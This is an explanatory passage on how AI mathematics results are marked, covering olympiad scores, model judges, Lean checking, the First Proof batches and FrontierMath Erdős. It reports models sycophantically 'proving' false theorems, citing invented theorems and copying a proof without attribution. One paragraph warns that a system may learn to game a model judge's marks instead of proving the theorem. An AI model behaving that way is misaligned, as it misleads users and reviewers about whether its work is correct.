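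Official juries have also marked some of the models' work. The organisers of the 2025 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, accepted six sets of solutions that they knew models had written. A DeepSeek model, running in a program that had it check and revise its own proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

### Who marked the international olympiad

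In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an unreleased model had solved five problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's solutions for the company, and the olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's. Balunovic and colleagues found that the best publicly available models scored below 40% on the same problems.

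Even marking by coordinators had no settled status. One coordinator wrote in *A Brief Perspective from an IMO Coordinator* that no formal rules governed AI participation and that nobody had defined what official certification would involve. The post also raises a concern about transparency. The olympiad publishes every contestant's marks, including the zeros, whereas a company that can choose whether to announce its result may withhold a bad one.

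| Year | System | Points of 42 | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI's unreleased model | 35 | Former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers, as reported |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots.note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, as reported |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | Claude-based agents, for an investor |
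| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 | 42, 41, 35 | Unofficial, published by Cline |

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their AI systems at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, where 7 of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), only these two AI results went through the official marking process. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) reports that, according to Xiaohongshu, the companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, had to meet a deadline and could not help their systems. Both articles rely mainly on what the companies announced.

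The other perfect scores from 2026 are weaker evidence. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tested four more models and reported 42 points for each, but agents based on Claude did the marking, and one of the four models came from Claude's developer. Another was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose best score was only 35 in *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, a test by the coding software company Cline. Das and Cline may have run the model differently, or the marking in one test may have been more lenient. Either way, an unofficial score can be off by as much as a whole problem.

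### How seven points are divided

To grade different solutions consistently, markers need a rubric that lists the steps that earn points. The USA olympiad doesn't publish one, so Petrov and colleagues wrote their own. The first problem of 2025 is short enough to use as an example. Given positive integers $k$ and $d$, the solver must prove that for every large enough odd $n$, all the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ are greater than $d$. For instance, if $n = 11$ and $k = 3$, the digits in base 22 are 2, 16 and 11, because $11^3 = 1331 = 2 \cdot 22^2 + 16 \cdot 22 + 11$.

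Counting places from zero on the right, the digit in place $i$ is

$$a_i = \left\lfloor \frac{n^k \bmod (2n)^{i+1}}{(2n)^i} \right\rfloor.$$

The remainder in the numerator is a multiple of $n^{i+1}$. It isn't zero, because $n^k$ is odd and $(2n)^{i+1}$ is even. It is therefore at least $n^{i+1}$, which gives

$$a_i \ge \left\lfloor \frac{n^{i+1}}{(2n)^i} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2^i} \right\rfloor.$$

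Since $n^k < (2n)^k$, there are at most $k$ digits, so $i$ is at most $k-1$. Every digit is greater than $d$ once $n$ reaches $2^{k-1}(d+1)$.

The rubric gives 1 point for a formula for the digits, 3 for rewriting it so that the remainder is in the numerator, 2 for the lower bound and 1 for choosing a large enough $n$. A solver who doesn't prove that there are at most $k$ digits loses the last point. Checking a hundred examples would earn no points under this rubric.

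Even experts disagree about how to mark harder proofs. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proofs, had several people mark 43 questions independently on a scale from 0 to 3. Two markers gave the same mark in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point in 89.6%. They agreed much more often on whether the end result was correct (93.7%) than on whether the logic was faulty (66.7%). Some markers rejected a proof because they didn't know that a theorem it cited was real.

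### Models as markers

Expert marking is slow and expensive. Scientific American reports that paid specialists met for two days to mark one set of research proofs. Many researchers therefore use a model judge, which marks a proof given the problem and, often, a rubric and a correct solution.

Models graded olympiad proofs badly in a 2025 test by Petrov and colleagues, who gave three models the rubric and a correct solution and had them re-mark proofs that humans had already marked. o3-mini gave QwQ 23.8 points for work that the human markers had given 1.2. Across the eleven models, the correlation between o3-mini's totals and the human ones is only about 0.18, so its marks are almost useless for judging which model did better. o4-mini was more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.65, but it overrated the four OpenAI models by 8.5 points on average and the other seven by 2.8. Petrov and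 colleagues treat this as bias towards OpenAI's models. It could also be a preference for clear writing, because they describe the proofs by o1-pro and o3-mini as unusually well presented, and o4-mini overrated these two models the most.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better agreement. Its set of tests, Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench, includes 60 proof problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced. The standard marks are 7 for a correct proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant progress and 0 otherwise, although human markers may use the values in between. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a reference solution and marking guidelines, marked the work of 14 public models. Its average marks correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

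These correlations describe averages over 30 problems, where mistakes on individual proofs partly cancel out. A judge that gave every model ten points too many would still have a perfect correlation. The 14 models also differed widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank. The correlation was 0.87 on 170 internal Google systems. Marking single proofs without a reference solution or guidelines was harder. The judges had to sort 1,000 proofs into four quality groups of roughly equal size, and the best judge, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

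A judge can also become less reliable when a system optimizes for its marks. *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, a 2026 paper on getting better proofs from existing models, used the IMO-Bench judge for most of its scores. The paper warns that the judge can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. It suggests treating a gap between the judge's marks and human marks as a possible sign that a system has learned to score well with the judge instead of proving the theorem.

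Newer AI judges are much better, at least on school olympiads. For the 2026 USA olympiad, the MathArena team had three models mark every solution, combined their marks and then reviewed all the solutions by hand.

| Model that wrote the proofs | After human review | Combined marks | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
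| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The judges agreed on the strongest model because nearly all of its proofs were correct. The weaker models' proofs contained more mistakes, and Gemini and Claude missed many of them. Gemini overrated Claude's proofs by more than its own, so the errors weren't simply a matter of each model favouring itself. The agreement between GPT-5.4 and the human reviewers is impressive, but it may be somewhat inflated because the reviewers checked existing marks rather than marking from scratch.

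### What Lean can check

A proof in Lean doesn't need a judge, because a computer checks every step. The computer accepts only complete proofs, so a proof that goes from one polynomial to all polynomials without justification would fail. A proof with a minor slip also fails, which Petrov and colleagues consider too harsh when the proof is mostly correct.

Lean can check a proof, but it can't check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone translates the problem about even $k$ into Lean using whole-number division, which rounds down. Then $10/3$ equals 3, so the expression is always an integer and the condition holds for every $k$. A model could prove this in one line, and Lean would accept the proof even though the claim is false in ordinary mathematics. A correct translation would state that $n+1$ divides the sum.

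For ArXivLean, the MathArena team's Lean test, a language model translates each statement into Lean and a human expert checks the translation. A program called Comparator checks that the model being tested hasn't used Lean's syntax to change the statement's meaning. The best score, 17.1%, is a poor measure of whether models can prove these theorems in ordinary language. *Beyond Benchmarks* points out that a single problem may need thousands of lines of code and concepts that nobody has yet defined in Lean.

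### When the model is better than its judge

A model judge can fail even when it only has to compare two final answers. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, audited Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems on which leading models score around 85%. A mathematician reviewed every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%), sometimes only to repair the typesetting, and set aside 247 that a program couldn't fairly mark, including 115 that ask for a proof and 54 that ask for an estimate. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's own rules, but the judge marked it wrong because it wasn't exact.

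Ballon and colleagues then tested five models on the remaining 4,181 problems. They marked the answers with two judges, GPT-5 mini and the original dataset's Omni-Judge. Their verdicts differed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases and found that 14 were due to faults in the dataset. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the others.

That percentage applies only to the disagreements, which make up about 8% of GPT-5's answers. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misjudged roughly 280 answers, or nearly 7%, not counting any mistakes that both judges made. GPT-5's total hardly changed because wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers nearly cancelled out. The errors did not cancel out for other models, and the choice of judge changed one model's score on the hardest problems by 12 points. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge.

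Most of Omni-Judge's mistakes came from failing to recognise equal expressions. For one problem the stored answer is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\; 2i-1),$$

and GPT-5 answered $\left\lceil n(n+1)/3 \right\rceil$. For $n = 4$, the sum is $1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7$, and $20/3$ rounded up is also 7. The two formulas agree for every $n$, but the judge has to do some mathematics to see this. As answers get more complicated, a weak judge rejects more correct ones, and the best models may then seem to have stopped improving.

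A better judge doesn't help if the stored answer is wrong. Another problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ for which $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The stored answer lists four pairs and leaves out others, such as $(9, 2)$, for which $85/17 = 5$. GPT-5 gave the complete solution. Omni-Judge marked it right, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the stored answer as correct.

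Omni-MATH also included a question about the perimeter of "the figure shown" but omitted the figure. GPT-5 responded with a request for the missing figure. Omni-Judge marked this wrong because the stored answer is 23, but it would have marked a guess of 23 correct.

### False theorems

Some tests reward a model for noticing that a problem is faulty. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected problems from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5 mini turn them into plausible but false theorems. An olympiad medallist then improved the wording and removed theorems that were meaningless or too easy to spot as false. One of the 504 remaining problems reuses the polynomial from the second USA olympiad problem, but the task is now to prove that it has no nonreal root.

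A model fails if it produces a supposed proof of the false theorem. Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, because the model accepts what the user claims. GPT-5 mini judged each reply three times, with the majority vote deciding, and agreed with human labels on 95% of 250 replies. This was easier than marking a proof, because the judge only had to tell whether the model had accepted the false claim.

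| Model | Solved the original problem | "Proved" the false theorem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4 | 46.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.4% | 70.2% |

Models that solved more of the original problems tended to fail less often, but DeepSeek-V3.1 is a clear exception. GPT-5 failed on 38.9% of the 321 problems that came from proof questions. Its overall failure rate was 29.0%, which implies a rate of only about 12% on the 183 that came from final-answer problems. On those, a model can calculate the real answer and see that it differs from the one in the theorem.

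Lack of ability explains only part of this. GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false versions of proof problems it couldn't solve, but also 21.5% of the false versions of those it could. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two rates were almost the same, at 43.2% and 42.4%. These rates are approximate because a small model judged whether the original proofs were correct. Petrov and colleagues also tried different instructions and extra training on examples of false theorems. Both helped considerably, but neither eliminated the behavior.

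Newer models still do this on BrokenArXiv, the MathArena team's test with false statements from research papers. GPT-5.4 failed on 62% of them and GPT-5.5 on 28%, even though GPT-5.4 had scored 95.2% on the USA olympiad. The statements are harder than competition problems, so these rates can't be compared directly with the 2025 rates, but the gap between the two models shows that this behaviour can change a lot from one model to the next.

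### Ninety-nine problems without an answer

The false theorems in *BrokenMath* are well posed, so a model can disprove them. Other flawed problems have no valid answer. If a question asks for the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 8, the right response is that no such triangle exists, because the two shorter sides add up to less than the longest. A model that applied Heron's formula without checking this would have to take the square root of a negative number.

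*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes 99 such problems. Its other 340 are graduate-level and research-related problems that mathematicians wrote for payment, authorship or both. The 99 flawed problems are submissions that the team had rejected because they contradicted themselves, lacked an assumption or had more than one answer. The flaws are therefore real mistakes by people trying to write sound problems, and are probably harder to notice than deliberate ones. A model gets the mark on these only if it identifies the flaw.

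| Model | Sound problems solved, average of three attempts | Flaws identified, average of three attempts | Flaws identified at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

All eleven models identified flaws in fewer than half of their attempts. GLM-5 fell half a percentage point short of half, well within the margin of error for 99 problems. It found nearly three quarters of the flaws at least once in three attempts, so it could often detect a flaw but didn't do so reliably.

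Son and colleagues describe recognising flawed problems as a goal that current training doesn't directly address. Results from the Qwen models support this. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, increasing model size and reasoning length helped the models solve more of the sound problems but not recognise more of the flawed ones. If training rewards only answers that match a stored one, a model gets no reward for reporting that a problem has no answer.

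In the first column, the comparison with closed models such as GPT-5 is unfair to GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. The team kept a problem for this part of the test only if several large open models, including those two, had failed to solve it, so both were bound to score low.

The scores for flawed problems also lack a control, since there is no figure for how often each model reports a flaw in a sound problem. A model that called every problem flawed might do very well on the 99 flawed ones, and GLM-5, which was best at finding flaws, solved fewer than a tenth of the sound problems.

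## Research problems, First Proof and the Erdős set

By 2026, leading models could solve most problems whose short answers a program can check, including the research-level ones in FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham describes the recipe for such tests as text-only problems that an expert can solve in several hours, that are easy to grade, and that human experts solve better than models do. He calls this recipe obsolete and says that a hard test must now give up at least one of these four features.

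Each of these choices has a drawback, though the one for adding pictures is probably the smallest. Burnham's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the assembly manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, but a test like this measures vision as well as reasoning. Longer tasks cost more to run, and experts have to spend time marking answers that no program can mark. If experts can't solve the problems, nobody knows in advance whether a model could.

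Most of the newest tests of research mathematics are either hard to grade or made up of problems that humans had not solved. The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have already solved, but it requires full proofs, which experts have to mark. Epoch AI has collected problems that nobody had solved, but whose solutions a computer can check.

### Ten questions in February

First Proof began as an informal experiment by eleven mathematicians. In February 2026 they published ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas, which are smaller statements used to prove a larger result. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The mathematicians posted the answers in encrypted form and planned to decrypt them about a week later. The secrecy wasn't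 perfect, because they had tried about twenty candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models, and the companies keep such chats for 3 and 30 days respectively.

The organisers said First Proof was not yet a benchmark, because they considered ten questions too few and had no marking scheme. But a much larger set would be difficult to collect, since they estimated that a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable questions a year.

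Publicly available models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI spent a week on the problems with an unreleased model, and says in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its ten attempts are probably correct. It had also counted a sixth, but changed its mind after the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's staff guided the model, so these results don't show what it could do alone.

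Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that the models together solved at least six problems, but that some of the proofs were nearly impossible to check. The organisers therefore ran the systems themselves for the next batch and recruited experts to mark the proofs.

### The June batch

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) set much stricter rules. The ten new problems came from outside mathematicians, who had unpublished proofs of at most eight pages and agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. Each system had to use publicly available models and had 24 hours to solve all ten problems without human help. The organisers then published the proofs, the referees' reports and the systems' logs.

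They also tried the candidate problems on several models and kept ten that none of those models had solved. As with MathArena's Apex set, this filter guarantees a low score for the models used in it. Those models didn't include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the strongest OpenAI model in the later test.

Thirty experts marked the solutions under random animal names. Each solution had two or three referees, who rated the proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. A mistake counted as minor if another expert could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. Proofs in the top two categories passed. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations were.

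| System, June 2026 | Main model | Passed, of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, ETH Zurich and Aarhus | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot harness, UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | the model itself, one prompt per problem | 5 | $117 |
| Momus, Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about $1,014 |

UCLA's harness received passing grades on the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed two that ChatGPT failed, but it produced nothing for Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would probably have solved that problem, as ChatGPT did. Technical faults also disrupted Momus, so its score may understate what it can do.

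The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether models could solve it. All four systems solved Problem 7, which had taken its authors a few hours. Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs for Problem 6, on which two mathematicians had worked for four to five months. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which had taken its author, Larry Guth, about two weeks of part-time work.

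### A correct answer with a false proof

Problem 3 in the June batch illustrates why experts had to read the proofs. Take several weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, and independent random numbers $v_i$ that equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The question is for which $p$ the following holds, whatever the weights:

$$\Pr\left[\sum_i w_i v_i \ge p\right] \ge p.$$

The value $p = 0.4$ fails. With three weights of $\frac{1}{3}$, the sum reaches 0.4 only if at least two of the $v_i$ equal 1. The probability of that is $3 \cdot 0.4^2 \cdot 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$, which is less than 0.4.

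The mathematicians who posed the problem suspect that the inequality holds for all $p$ up to $\frac{1}{3}$, but their proof only covers $p \le 10^{-46}$. ChatGPT and UCLA's system each produced a proof meant to cover the whole range up to $\frac{1}{3}$. The referees rejected both because they relied on unproved lemmas that the cited papers don't seem to contain, and UCLA's version of one lemma was false. ProofCouncil proved the inequality only for certain fractions, such as $p = \frac{1}{k}$ for whole numbers $k$, and its proof passed. If the inequality does hold up to $\frac{1}{3}$, grading only the final answer would have accepted both flawed proofs and rejected ProofCouncil's.

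Other attempts failed because they relied on invented citations. On Guth's problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers, which contains no such theorem.

Some correct proofs had citation problems too. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had also contributed the problem. ProofCouncil copied parts of the argument line by line, including the labels, without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a person who wrote such a paper would have been accused of plagiarism. ProofCouncil's proof still passed because the grade depended mainly on whether the mathematics was correct.

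### Nine out of ten in October

For the third batch, the organisers raised the page limit for human proofs to twelve and tested five systems. First Proof (2026) reports that reviewers graded the proofs on correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. A system scored zero on any problem for which it submitted nothing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results by system.

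| System, October 2026 | Type | Correct, of 10 | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic harness, based on GPT-6 Astra | 9 | on |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's model itself | 7 | on |
| MerLean | Academic harness | 4 | on |
| Siege | Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | off |
| Humanize | Harness for Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 | off |

ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and Astra alone cost $36, so ProofCouncil's two additional correct proofs cost more than $900 each. Astra was also much cheaper than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had been in June. First Proof says that both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model solved two more problems than before. For ProofCouncil, that is true only if its June score counts as seven, including the problem it lost to the server errors.

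The penalty for wrong proofs reflects the work of reading them. Suppose that a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and a system has probability $q$ of being right. If it submits its proof, its expected score is

$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1,$$

so it should submit only if $q$ is above one half. Under these rules, a system with three correct proofs, two wrong ones and five problems withheld would score 1. A system with four correct proofs and six wrong ones would score −2, although it solved more problems.

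Siege withheld its answers to five of the ten problems and solved three of the other five. Astra submitted answers to all ten and got seven right, so Siege's caution did not make its proofs more reliable than Astra's. This comparison is weak, however, because Siege submitted only five proofs.

The reviewers judged the citations adequate in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. First Proof calls this a substantial improvement on earlier batches. The writing remained weak, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

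Humanize, which used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), cost about $2,000 in total, and every solution it produced contained major errors. Reviewers considered it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight systems are much further behind in research mathematics than the four months Epoch AI had measured on general tests. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one model in one harness, and Humanize had no web search, which made earlier results harder to find.

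### What ten problems can show

Ten problems are enough to distinguish ProofCouncil from Humanize. If the two were equally good, there would be only about a 0.4% chance of the same system winning all nine problems on which they differed. But ProofCouncil's lead over Astra is weak evidence that it is better. Even if it solved every problem that Astra did and two more, one of two equally good systems would win both of those extra problems half the time. The 95% interval for a score of 9 out of 10 runs from about 60% to 98%, and for 7 out of 10 from about 40% to 89%.

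The batches are also hard to compare. OpenAI's model improved its score from five problems to seven, but the problems, the length limit and the marking had all changed. The 2026 survey *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the June and October results into one success rate. Each batch also has only about one problem per field, so a model's failure on the single problem about von Neumann algebras is hardly evidence of its ability in that field as a whole.

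Ten marked proofs provide information that a percentage can't. The June reports show that models often write out the routine steps in great detail and pass over the hardest one. This happened with several systems and in several fields, so mathematicians know where to look first when they check a proof.

First Proof only covers the last stage of research, after somebody has found the right question. *CROWDMATH* (Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues, 2026) tested a different skill by giving models online discussions in which people had solved open problems together. The models were good at picking the next post but often couldn't tell a post that completed a proof from one that only made progress. These models were older than Astra, so the weakness may have shrunk since.

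### Unsolved problems with checkable solutions

Epoch AI released a pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve these problems, so there was no solution to leak. Each problem asks for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), models attempt each problem four times and can search the web. If the program accepts a solution, a mathematician has to confirm it before it counts.

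Few research questions fit this format, because most ask for a proof of a general statement. Even a suitable question may have no solution of the required kind. For example, Erdős studied systems of rules of the form "the number leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $m$", each with a different $m$, such that every whole number satisfies at least one rule. These five rules work:

| Divide by | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
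|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The pattern repeats every 12 numbers, so a program only has to check 0 to 11. Nobody knows whether a finite system exists in which every $m$ is odd and greater than 1. If one does, a model could submit it for a program to check, but if none does, no model can pass a test that requires an example.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch AI estimates 10 to 40% of the Open Problems are unsolvable, so the highest achievable score is unknown. Epoch AI removed two of the problems in July 2026 because their checking programs might have rejected correct solutions. Burnham says in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the main bottleneck is finding suitable problems, and that models don't help much with this.

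### Sixty-eight problems in Lean

In September 2026 Epoch AI released another set, FrontierMath Erdős, which accepts proofs of general statements. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website. From the 652 that were still open, he chose those he considered most interesting and difficult, and these became the set's 68 conjectures. Each solution had to be worthy of a high-level journal if a human had found it.

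Each conjecture is stated in Lean, so a computer can check the proofs. A model can solve a problem by proving either the conjecture or its negation. The question about odd divisors is in this set too, and a proof that no such system exists would count as a solution.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. The model has no internet access but can search 476,000 older mathematics papers. Of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any. It disproved Problem 74 for $218 and proved Problem 126 for $247, scoring 3%.

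Luck in a single attempt doesn't explain Astra's two solutions. When Epoch AI repeated the test, Astra solved Problem 74 in six of six attempts and Problem 126 in four of four. Without such repeats, two solutions to none would usually be weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68:

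| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none of them would have counted under the benchmark's limit. One disproof of Problem 1 came from the official run. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so Epoch AI used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. When OpenAI published the real prices, the disproof turned out to have cost $405, and Epoch AI removed it from the score.

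The score of 2 out of 68 is the right figure for comparing models, because they all had the same limits. The five solutions show that Astra can do more with a larger budget, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000 in computing. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate.

By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The count includes every solution from anyone, whatever it cost, so it isn't the score of any model.

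### Hard problems and neglected ones

There is no human score to compare with the 3%. People had solved none of the 68 problems when the test began, but nobody had asked a group of mathematicians to spend 72 hours on each. Astra's two solutions therefore show that it can produce new mathematics, but not that it would do better than experts given the same time.

The difficulty of an open problem is also unknown until somebody solves it. Some problems stay open because hardly anyone has tried them. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known methods. He selected the 68 partly to avoid such problems, but concedes that some may still have surprisingly simple solutions. Astra's disproof of Problem 74, for example, uses an elementary argument.

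Neglect can't explain Problem 1, which Erdős first considered in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set $\{1, 2, 4, 8\}$ has this property, and so does $\{3, 5, 6, 7\}$, whose largest number is smaller. For a set of $n$ numbers with largest number $N$, Erdős asked whether the ratio

$$\frac{N}{2^n}$$

always stays above some fixed positive value. It is $\frac{8}{16} = 0.5$ for the first set and $\frac{7}{16} \approx 0.44$ for the second. Before Astra, the best known constructions had brought it down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes, so the answer to Erdős's question is no.

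*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) uses conjectures sampled at random from recent papers, so its problems don't depend on one mathematician's taste. This gives a better idea of how often models can settle an ordinary conjecture, but many of the problems may have had little attention, so success on them is less impressive.

A problem listed as open may already have a solution in the literature. In April, while choosing problems for the second batch, the First Proof organisers dropped one candidate because a model had found a paper from which the result quickly followed. Bloom's knowledge of the Erdős problems makes this less likely for his set. A model may also have combined published ideas that nobody had put together before. That is harder to rule out, though mathematicians would often regard it as legitimate research.

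### Checking solutions and using up problems

Human review limits how often anyone can run First Proof, since each new system needs a new round of marking. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, but that the June referees had two days.

Lean removes most of this work but makes the task harder for the model. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about unit distances with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised. As with ArXivLean, scores on the Erdős set may therefore understate mathematical ability.

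Sets of open problems also shrink as people and models solve them. The 17 published solutions may enter the training data of later models, and Epoch AI plans to compare those models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. If the easier problems are solved first, the remaining set will be harder than the original, so a later model could score 3% on it and still be much better than Astra.

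Some mathematicians object to using up open problems in this way. Twenty-eight Fields Medal winners warned in a September open letter that AI companies could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. In an October lecture, Terence Tao said that continuing to blindly optimise problem-solving alone would be "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

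### AI in preprints and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Part of the rise may be due to mathematicians becoming more willing to mention it. The 6% that credited AI with a substantial research contribution is more informative. It suggests that models are already useful to a fair number of mathematicians, but these mathematicians chose the problems and could correct the mistakes, which First Proof and the Erdős test don't allow. The figure also leaves out most failed attempts, since they rarely lead to a preprint.

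OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports at least 372 solved problems out of about 4,000 that the company gave the model. The success rate is about 9% if the proofs are correct. This isn't comparable with Astra's 3% on the Erdős set, because the problems, the model and the budget were all different.

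Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with formal code that a computer can check. Experts have to read the proofs for the other 245, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts by late October, none of which had a Lean proof. Three out of 722 is low, but it includes only errors found within a few weeks.

The Erdős set provides some independent support for these results. Bloom chose its problems before the release, and Epoch AI now lists many of them as solved by OpenAI's proofs. This makes it unlikely that the company solved only obscure problems.

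OpenAI had also claimed in September that the same model solved the Navier-Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. In October, Hindustan Times still described the result as a claim, and it should be treated as unconfirmed until specialists accept the proof.

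OpenAI hasn't published which of the roughly 4,000 problems its model failed to solve. With that list, mathematicians could check whether the model failed mostly in particular fields or on problems that people had already worked on for a long time.

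## Forecasts of mathematics scores since 2021

In the 2021 MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to solve 40% of the problems. Sixteen months later, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's Minerva passed 40% using a majority vote among its sampled answers.

The calculation assumes that accuracy rises by the same number of points each time the number of parameters grows tenfold. The two GPT-2 scores behind it, 5.4% and 6.9%, differ by 1.5 points for a factor of 15 in size, or

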